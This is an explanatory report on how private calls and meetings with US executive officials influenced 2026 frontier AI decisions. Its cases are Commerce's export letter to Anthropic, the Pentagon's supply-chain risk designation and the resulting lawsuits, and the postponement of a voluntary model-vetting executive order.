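# Informal access to executive officials and its influence on frontier AI safety decisions

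## How the US government decides about frontier models, and where private access enters

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable available at the time. No US federal statute sets the conditions for releasing one, so the decisions fall to the president, the president's staff, and executive departments such as Commerce and the Treasury. On several occasions in 2026, these officials made frontier safety decisions, meaning they decided whether, when, to whom or under what safeguards a company could release a frontier model or let people use it. In some cases, they had spoken privately shortly beforehand with the leaders of the company concerned or of another company with a stake in the outcome.

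Two episodes from June 2026 differed widely in how much outsiders could see. The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, was considering a rule on how language models must safeguard government data, according to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026). Agencies normally publish such procurement rules in draft, and anyone can then submit comments, which go into a public file. In the same month, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised a concern by telephone about the safety of Anthropic's models. Amazon's point of contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* noted. An Amazon spokesperson would not share details of any such discussions, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In a letter on Friday 12 June,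 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed government approval before giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not effectively verify its users' nationality, Fortune (2026) reported, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

The procurement rule would go through a formal process, meaning a decision procedure set by law or a published rule, with stated criteria, a record and a way to challenge the result. Jassy's call was a case of informal access, which is the ability to reach a deciding official directly, outside any procedure that is open to others or leaves a public record. Informal access is legal and can be useful. A company that discovers a dangerous flaw in a widely used model has good reason to phone someone who can act the same day, because a two-month comment period would be too slow.

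### The formal routes

Congress can pass a statute. Hearings, amendments and recorded votes show who argued for what, and anyone the law injures can challenge it in court on constitutional grounds. Changing the law takes another act of Congress. So far Congress has introduced bills on frontier models but enacted none, and in June 2026 Axios described Capitol Hill as frozen on AI ahead of the midterm elections.

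An agency can make binding rules if Congress has given it the authority. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, it publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, takes written comments, and issues the final rule with a statement of reasons that answers the significant objections. People harmed by the rule can sue, and a court can set it aside if the agency exceeded its authority, skipped a required step or reasoned arbitrarily. The process often takes more than a year, while developers release new models every few months. The Act exempts military and foreign affairs functions, and an agency can skip the comments if it shows good cause, such as an emergency.

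An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. Drafts usually go through the Office of Management and Budget and the Justice Department, and the agencies concerned send their objections. The public sees only the signed text. A person harmed by an agency carrying out an order can sue, but an order that only tells officials to design a voluntary programme gives almost nobody grounds to do so. A later president can revoke an order without anyone else's approval.

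The order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 relies largely on voluntary measures. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, describes its terms. Agencies had 60 days to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, developers may give the government and a group of "trusted partners" access to a model for up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out reading the framework as a mandatory licensing or approval scheme.

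Export licensing gives the government more power, with less public disclosure. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before anyone gives foreign persons certain goods, software or technology. The lists of controlled items are public, but the statute keeps licence applications confidential, and Commerce can impose a requirement on a single company by letter, as it did with Anthropic. The company can apply for a licence and appeal a refusal within the department. In court, it can argue only that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority under the statute, because Congress exempted these functions from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, as well as from its public comment requirement. Customers and competitors may never see the letter, which makes the requirement even harder for them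 to challenge.

Finally, a developer can agree to let the government test a model. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, announced such agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remain unreleased. The public record consists of whatever the parties choose to release, and they can withdraw it. The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* reports that the May announcement was removed from the government's website within days, with no explanation even to the staff who took it down. An outsider has no binding decision to challenge. A company can in principle decline the terms, but Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University whom 高 quotes, thinks it has no room to refuse once the White House sees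 a national security risk in its model.

### Which office does what

*Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical specialists in government, describes the division of labour in June 2026. The table follows that division and lists the formal tasks under the 2 June order and existing law.

| Office | Formal task |
|---|---|
| White House staff | Coordinate the agencies and advise on most of the work; the order gives the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, a part in several core tasks |
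| National Cyber Director (a White House office with a few dozen staff) | Advises at nearly every step; reportedly led much of the order's drafting |
| Treasury | Leads a clearinghouse that finds and helps patch software flaws; co-leads the classified benchmark and the voluntary framework |
| Commerce | Administers export controls through its Bureau of Industry and Security |
| CAISI, within Commerce | Tests models under voluntary agreements; the order gives its parent agency only an advisory role |
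| National Security Agency | Its director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" under the order |

These tasks have been a poor guide to who decides. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, pointed out that the order gives Commerce only a consultative role in developing the classified tests. Yet within two weeks Commerce was asserting wide authority over access to models. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reports that a Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about CAISI's absence from the order. Treasury, which has traditionally focused on bank security, had almost no role in AI policy at the start of the year.

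The officials also disagreed among themselves. In May, Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought a top White House cyber official was moving too slowly. By June the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, thought Treasury had become too involved, according to Axios' unnamed sources; a White House spokesperson said the two men were working closely together. In August 高 found that the White House had still put no single department or official in charge, and that Cairncross, Bessent and Lutnick were leading jointly. A company leader with a concern can therefore choose which official to call, and the options keep changing as officials come and go.

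In October Trump added another body, the "Super Intelligence Force," and named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a membership that includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). GovCIO Media's *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies* describes a September order that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence." The Force's name matches that wording, as does CAISI's new name, CAISSI.

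### What sets informal access apart

Informal access is easy to confuse with registered lobbying, campaign donations and the revolving door. Registered lobbying is legally defined, paid work that is recorded in filings. A lobbyist may also have informal access, as may a chief executive who is not a lobbyist. A campaign donation may help the donor get a meeting, but federal campaign filings record the donation and not the meeting. The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the firms or lobbies that deal with them, and it helps explain why some people already know the officials they contact.

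Official consultation is the hardest kind of access to classify as formal or informal. A Federal Register notice that asks for comments is plainly formal. On 4 August 2026, Cairncross's office invited more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, to the White House to review the voluntary framework. The June order gave the office a mandate to do this, but the meeting was closed, and 高 reports that the White House disclosed the details only to the companies that attended. According to Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026), developers of open-source models were largely left out of the preview. Under the definition above, the companies that attended had informal access, even though the invitation was official. Trump said that Clayton's force would reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and infrastructure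 providers as well as AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Whether that access counts as formal or informal will depend largely on whether the force publishes whom it met and what they asked for.

### What disclosure law covers and misses

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, the main federal law on private influence, defines a "lobbying contact" broadly. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of Lobbying Activities* (2021), the term includes any oral or written communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation, a regulation, an executive order or the running of a federal programme, including its licences. Covered officials include the president, the vice president, everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, and cabinet secretaries. Many of the calls and dinners of 2026 could qualify if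 judged only by their content.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act leaves a gap in who has to report. A person counts as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact for a client, and only if lobbying takes up at least 20 percent of the person's time for that client over three months. Few chief executives come near that threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a defence contractor's head who travels to Washington to discuss a contract renewal with a Pentagon official. Because he is under the 20 percent threshold, his company does not report his name. The company has registered because of its other lobbyists, though, so it must count his plane ticket and a share of his salary in its quarterly lobbying expenses.

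Even a complete filing would reveal little about lobbying on a particular decision. A quarterly report lists the issues, the lobbyists, and the agencies or houses of Congress they contacted. It need not name the officials or date the conversations, so a reader might learn only that a company lobbied the Treasury about AI some time between April and June. The Act also exempts written answers to an official's request for specific information, as well as comments in a public proceeding, though those comments are already on the record.

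People who register as lobbyists mostly comply with disclosure rules. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, estimated in its *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026) that 94 percent of quarterly filers could document their income and expenses. Compliance was weaker on past government work, and 22 percent of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who had not fully disclosed their earlier federal jobs. GAO drew its sample from filed reports, so its figures don't cover anyone who never had to file. Federal lobbying revenue reached a record of more than $5 billion in the first year of Trump's second term, but Bloomberg Law's *Social Media 'Unlobbyists' Sway Powerful But Dodge Disclosure* (2026) notes that this total largely omits former lawmakers who advise clients on strategy, as well as influencers and public relations work.

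White House visitor logs could fill part of the gap, though they would not record telephone calls. Barack Obama was the first president to release them, and Joe Biden did so monthly. An official told the Washington Examiner that Trump would not release them in his second term, as he had not in his first (*Trump White House will not release visitor logs*, 2025). No law compels him to, and the Presidential Records Act keeps the logs from the public until five years after a president leaves office. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that they are not "agency records" open to freedom of information requests (Knight Institute, *Doyle v. U.S. Dep't of Homeland Sec*). During that lawsuit the Secret Service admitted that it had no system for tracking the president's visitors at Mar-a-Lago, according to the National Security Archive (2018), one of the plaintiffs.

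Disclosure rules are weakest for the president's own staff. A freedom of information request can obtain a cabinet secretary's calendar, subject to exemptions and long delays, but the same request to the president's closest advisers fails because the courts do not treat them as an agency. No general law requires those advisers to log private conversations about pending decisions. A 1993 executive order requires a public log of meetings with outsiders about regulations under White House review, but it does not cover export-control letters or the drafting of executive orders.

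In 2026 even the duty to preserve records came into dispute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of *Freedom of the Press Foundation v. Trump*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel declared the Presidential Records Act "invalid in its entirety" on 1 April. On 20 May a federal judge ordered officials to follow the Act and keep their text messages, including those on Signal, according to *Judge rules Trump White House must comply with Presidential Records Act* (2026) by CREW, a plaintiff in the litigation. American Oversight's *Trump Still Wants to Keep Presidential Records Secret* (2026) reported that the administration appealed. At the hearing, the appeal judges pressed the administration's lawyer to name a limit to the president's power over his papers, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. If the order stands,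 the messages will be preserved, but the public could not request them before 2034.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Even if the call and the decision are both certain, the call may not have caused the decision. The official may already have agreed with the caller, or the same event may have prompted both. For example, a serious flaw in a model could lead another company's chief executive to call and officials to act. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave an explanation for the June export controls that has little to do with Amazon's influence. According to Fortune (2026), he said the administration acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to do what officials asked.

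Much of the evidence also comes from anonymous sources who have a side in the dispute. An official told Axios that the administration had talked with Anthropic for hours early that Friday, trying to get it to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call with a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat. Each account favors the side that gave it, though both may be accurate.

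Failed approaches to officials rarely become news, so the reported successes do not show how often a call works. Six successful calls would produce the same six stories whether there were eight calls in total or six hundred. Statistical studies of lobbying can reduce this problem by comparing many contacts, but an account of a single case cannot. The June case does include a visible failure, so direct access did not guarantee a result even that day. Anthropic also spoke to the White House by phone, arguing that the technique for getting around its safeguards was simple and that other available models could do the same, but Fortune reports that officials were unmoved.

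Four questions help separate these difficulties. The first is who spoke to whom, and whether the claim rests on a document, a named person or an anonymous source. The second is what changed afterwards. A new date or a deleted clause that matches the caller's request is better evidence than a general shift in tone. The third is what record exists that someone outside the conversation could check. The fourth is what other explanations fit the same facts. In the June case there are at least three: the flaw itself, Anthropic's refusal to withdraw the model, and an earlier quarrel between the company and the Pentagon, which Sacks says played no part.

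## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and its return to White House talks

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over a contract clause. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The terms of use for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two prohibitions. By early March 2026 President Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the department had never publicly applied to a US company.

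Much of the detail became public only because Anthropic sued. The fullest account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin decided one of the company's two cases without a trial. She drew on emails, internal memos and sworn statements from both sides.

### The talks and the ultimatum

After 18 months of vetting, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Biddle (2026) reports in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that Google, OpenAI and xAI signed deals of the same size that month. The two prohibitions were in force throughout, but only as written terms, since Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of blocking prohibited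 uses.

Relations with the White House were already poor. In October 2025 Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay about his fear of increasingly capable AI. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, responded on X that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." He meant that it was scaring people into supporting rules that would burden smaller competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied publicly that the company agreed with the administration on much of AI policy, and cited its Pentagon contract. Sacks denied targeting Anthropic, pointing out that the White House had recently approved Claude for use across the government. Lin's order does not connect Sacks to the Pentagon's decision.

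Between December 2025 and early March 2026, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. He also offered to help the department switch to another supplier. On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so the requirement was not specific to Anthropic. Amodei also published a long essay calling for "bright red lines," and news reports quoted Hegseth as saying he would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars."

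Amodei met Hegseth in person on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply it.

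Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump posted an order on Truth Social for all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that he was directing the supply chain risk designation and that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Neither post cited any legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (2026). Anthropic said that evening that neither the department nor the White House had told it directly where the negotiations stood (Bloomberg, *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation*, 2026).

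The negotiations continued. On 2 March Michael wrote the memo that justified the designation, calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat," and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received notice of the designation the same day.

### What the designation does in law

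Hegseth used two statutes. One, Section 3252, lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts involving national security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command. Congress passed it out of concern about malicious code and counterfeit parts. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. It does not let the secretary bar a company from working with other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with that company on unrelated work.

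Section 3252 requires internal checks instead of the hearing a contractor normally gets before the government bars it. The secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell congressional committees which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. The department's regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

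The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which gives the head of any agency a similar power over that agency's purchases. Its definition of supply chain risk covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person" and does not use the word "adversary." The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but if there is an urgent national security need, the agency can act immediately and complete those steps later. Challenges under the 2018 Act go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explained that Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the two laws have separate review processes.

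### What the courts ruled

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March, arguing that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a fair process, exceeded both statutes and acted without a reasoned basis. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the department reviewed its own designation in June and upheld it.

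On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. The government's entire rationale was Michael's four-page memo, written one business day after the two posts. In it he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin noted that many suppliers of defence software could do the same, and that the department tests each new model before using it.

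Lin also found that the department had skipped the internal checks. It had not discussed less intrusive measures in its files or its letters to Congress. The risk assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael said that his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation, but the department had not changed the regulation. Lin rejected outright only the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

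The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the 2018 Act on 25 September, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for finding a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority worried less about secret sabotage than about Claude's open restrictions. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions," according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

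The difference between the statutes may explain part of the disagreement, because Lin's reasoning about sabotage relied on the word "adversary." But it cannot explain why Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that it had not, based on largely the same events.

| Measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
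| Trump's order that all agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all ties with Anthropic | Lin struck it down; the government conceded that no statute authorised it |
| Designation under Section 3252 | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 Act | In force; Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |

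Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). On 20 November, Morse predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The court has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

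### Mythos and the partial thaw

On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit left the designation in place, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The project gave selected organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use the model, and later gave government partners access too.

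On 17 April Amodei and senior White House officials discussed "opportunities for collaboration" on Mythos, according to a sworn statement by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. The government did not dispute the statement, which describes the talks as "productive and constructive." Lin's order does not name the officials. Without the lawsuit, the public would have depended on what the participants chose to tell reporters.

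At about the same time, according to news reports that Lin cites, the Office of Management and Budget began preparing rules that would let agencies use Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. The National Security Agency and NASA began deploying it. NASA and other civilian agencies could legally use it because Lin's March injunction had suspended Trump's ban. The National Security Agency's use is harder to explain, since the agency belongs to the Defense Department, whose designation under the 2018 Act was still in force. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was telling a court that Anthropic was too risky to be its supplier.

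The meeting may have helped, but the model is a simpler explanation for the change. Mythos was good at finding software flaws, and agencies that defend or attack computer networks had an obvious use for it. The reports place the budget office's work and the White House talks at around the same time, so they cannot show that one led to the other. Direct access had not helped Amodei in February, when he met Hegseth, but by April he had a model that officials wanted.

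The improvement in relations did not extend to the Pentagon's leadership. The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, the same month that the Commerce Department's letter led to the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

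### Punishment or a customer's choice

Lin concluded that the government had set out to make an example of a critic. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press." In his post, Hegseth accused the company of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal." Lin found no sign that anyone in the department had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk before the dispute became public. She also thought it plausible that officials would have quietly signed a contract once they had publicly punished the company, which fits Michael's email of 4 March.

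The government's defenders see it as a customer that refused to let a supplier dictate how it used a product. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but cannot embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations." Michael said Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting that it would need to call them in real time for permission to cross one of their red lines. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, although Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection. A commander could reasonably prefer a supplier that raised no such doubts.

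That preference justifies ending the contract, which Lin agreed the department was free to do. It does not explain a ban at agencies with no military role, or an order to contractors that the government's own lawyers declined to defend. Retaliation explains those measures better. It is less clear whether retaliation explains the exclusion from the Pentagon's own systems, and the only appeals court to rule on that exclusion has sided with the department.

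Many outsiders supported Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists briefs from former military leaders, 149 former judges, technology trade associations and Catholic theologians. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, also filed a brief in their personal capacities.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal for the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Hegseth's post. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. The Pentagon appeared to have given OpenAI the same limits it was punishing Anthropic for seeking.

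OpenAI's published wording was weaker than that comparison implies. It allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes and tied the limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Anthropic had wanted to prohibit some uses even where the law allowed them, because it thought surveillance law was out of date. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's arrangement "safety theater." He wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because it had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. Amodei was writing about a rival during the dispute, and his memo is not independent evidence of the department's motives.

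The contracts could show whether better relations helped OpenAI get better terms, but the public has seen only some of them. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages after The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act. The pages, many of them heavily redacted, include one contract for OpenAI's work on classified networks. In September The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalents. On the available evidence, OpenAI accepted the clause that Anthropic refused, which is enough to explain the different treatment at the contract stage. Good relations may have helped OpenAI get its limits written down, but no public document shows whether they did.

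### What a court could repair

Lin could order agencies to stop enforcing the ban and remove one of the two designations, but she could not make anyone buy Claude. Her order lets agencies lawfully end their contracts. Her first injunction came four weeks after the posts. By then, several agencies had cut off access, some within hours, and more than a hundred business customers had asked Anthropic what the dispute meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract had switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

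A court also needs a decision to review. Hegseth announced his order to contractors on X, so Lin had a written decision to strike down. She observed that the department has wide freedom to choose contractors and could enforce the same policy by quietly declining to hire companies that kept working with Anthropic.

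## The executive order postponed after calls to the president

On 21 May 2026 President Trump was due to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in front of leaders of the big AI companies. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some guests were already in the air. On 2 June he signed an almost identical order without a ceremony. Several news organisations reported that David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and the heads of two companies that build AI models had talked him out of signing the first version by phone. Both versions are now public, one through a leak, so they can be compared.

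### From drug approval to a voluntary scheme

The order was a response to the ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find software flaws. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that soon after Anthropic announced the model in April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called Wall Street chief executives to an urgent meeting about it.

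White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the plans around the end of April, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The public learned of them on Monday 4 May, when The New York Times broke the story. The options then included a formal government review of new models and a weaker system in which officials would see models first but could not block them. A White House official would say only that any announcement "will come directly from the president," according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

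On 6 May Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, described a strict version of the order. He said companies might release new models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug," according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). New drugs need approval from the Food and Drug Administration before they can be sold, so the comparison implied that each model would need a licence. The same day Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, wrote on X that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers" (Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026)). Hassett later told CNBC that nobody had in mind "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs," according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting*.

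Work on an order continued. The Daily Signal's *Administration Mulls AI Regulation Executive Orders, but Substance in Flux* (2026) reported that Wiles had also written that she wanted the "best and safest tech" deployed rapidly, and that Bessent was saying the government's job was "maintaining safety." Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) reported that officials from several departments spent weeks negotiating the wording. The Commerce Department wanted its testing centre, CAISI, to keep leading on evaluations, while the intelligence agencies wanted that job themselves. Trump's mid-month trip to Beijing caused further delay.

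By Tuesday 19 May industry officials had a summary of the draft order. Developers could volunteer to show the government their most capable models up to 90 days early, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models counted. Cai, Haslett and Wendler (2026) reported in *Trump yanked AI order after David Sacks raised industry concerns* that industry officials had asked for a 14-day window. One of their sources said that industry had also wanted the intelligence agencies to lead the reviews. The NSA's role largely met that request, but the window stayed at 90 days.

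### Supporters who wanted stricter rules

Some of Trump's political allies thought a voluntary scheme was too weak. On 18 May, more than 60 of them, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, sent him a letter asking him to test and approve the most powerful models before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Polls of Republican voters also showed support for testing AI systems. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted between 8 and 10 May, 47 percent of 750 Republican voters strongly supported letting the federal government test advanced systems for national security risks before release, and another 30 percent somewhat supported it. In the same group's survey, 71 percent preferred mandatory testing, 17 percent preferred voluntary testing by companies and 12 percent preferred releasing models without any testing, according to The Hill's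 *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026). A poll on 7 May found 90 percent of Trump voters in favour of vetting before deployment and 3 percent against (The Daily Signal's *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order to Protect Americans*). The day after the cancellation, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing. In that poll, 87 percent wanted the government to be able to block models that threaten national security.

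Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for AI safeguards. The question on government testing from Americans for Responsible Innovation also told respondents that Trump was considering the plan, which probably raised support among Republicans. The figures do not show how much voters cared about model testing compared with other issues. Even allowing generously for these weaknesses, the polls do not seem to give Trump a reason to cancel a voluntary scheme.

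### Who called, and when

Sacks had stepped down as AI and crypto adviser in late March, but he still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers. Earlier in the week of the ceremony, officials who had worked on the order briefed him on it. They included Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Sacks told them he could accept the order but pushed for a shorter window, according to *Silicon override* (2026), a Washington Post report.

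Sacks began to raise objections on Wednesday night. A senior White House official told Cai and colleagues that Sacks called the president the next morning, "unbeknownst to anybody, his own staff included, and derailed it." The official was speaking anonymously about a defeat for the staff who had prepared the order, and Sacks did not respond to the reporters, but other outlets also reported that he intervened. On his podcast earlier that month, he had said that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist," because companies were already holding back models like Mythos.

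According to the anonymous accounts, Sacks told Trump that companies were already cooperating with the government, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system could become compulsory in practice. He also warned that companies might have to delay minor updates and that a future administration could abuse the system. The officials who drafted the order replied that 90 days was only a maximum, so minor updates would not have to wait, and that the order would not bind a future administration.

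That last reply only partly answers Sacks. A future president could write a stricter order from scratch, but it would be easier with a classified test, trained staff and a list of covered models already in place. On the podcast, Sacks had accused "AI ideologues or doomers" of using Mythos to build "a permanent new infrastructure in Washington." Supporters of the order could accept that prediction and still want the infrastructure, since the government would need it in an emergency.

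The evidence is weaker for the other two callers, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, Tesla and the AI developer xAI, and Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta. Semafor reported that Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks persuaded the White House to call off the order, with help from sympathetic officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that all three men spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning.

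The Post also credited calls from all three, but gave a different timeline. One of its sources said that Trump decided to postpone the order after talking to Sacks and other industry leaders, and spoke to Musk and Zuckerberg later, on Thursday afternoon. Trump had already told reporters that morning that he was postponing it. The source said that after the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg, Trump told his staff the order could not move forward.

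Musk called the Post's story false. He wrote on X that he still did not know what was in the order and that "the president only spoke to me after declining to sign." Meta also said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only afterwards, according to The Standard's *Who killed Trump's AI order*. The Post's own timeline supports both accounts, though both men had reason to deny stopping a safety measure that many voters liked, and the White House has released no call log that could settle the matter. Based on that timeline, Sacks's call may have caused the cancellation, while the calls with Musk and Zuckerberg can at most have made Trump less willing to reschedule. The Post's sources said the tech leaders as a group warned that vetting could hold back AI development, but did not say what either man argued individually.

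### Other reasons for the cancellation

Trump may have needed little persuading. One source told Axios that the order was delayed mainly because he "just hates regulation," and that it was "just something doomers wanted," a term for people who fear an AI catastrophe. He had scrapped Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. On 21 May he told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the new order and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. "I really thought that could have been a blocker," he said, according to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026).

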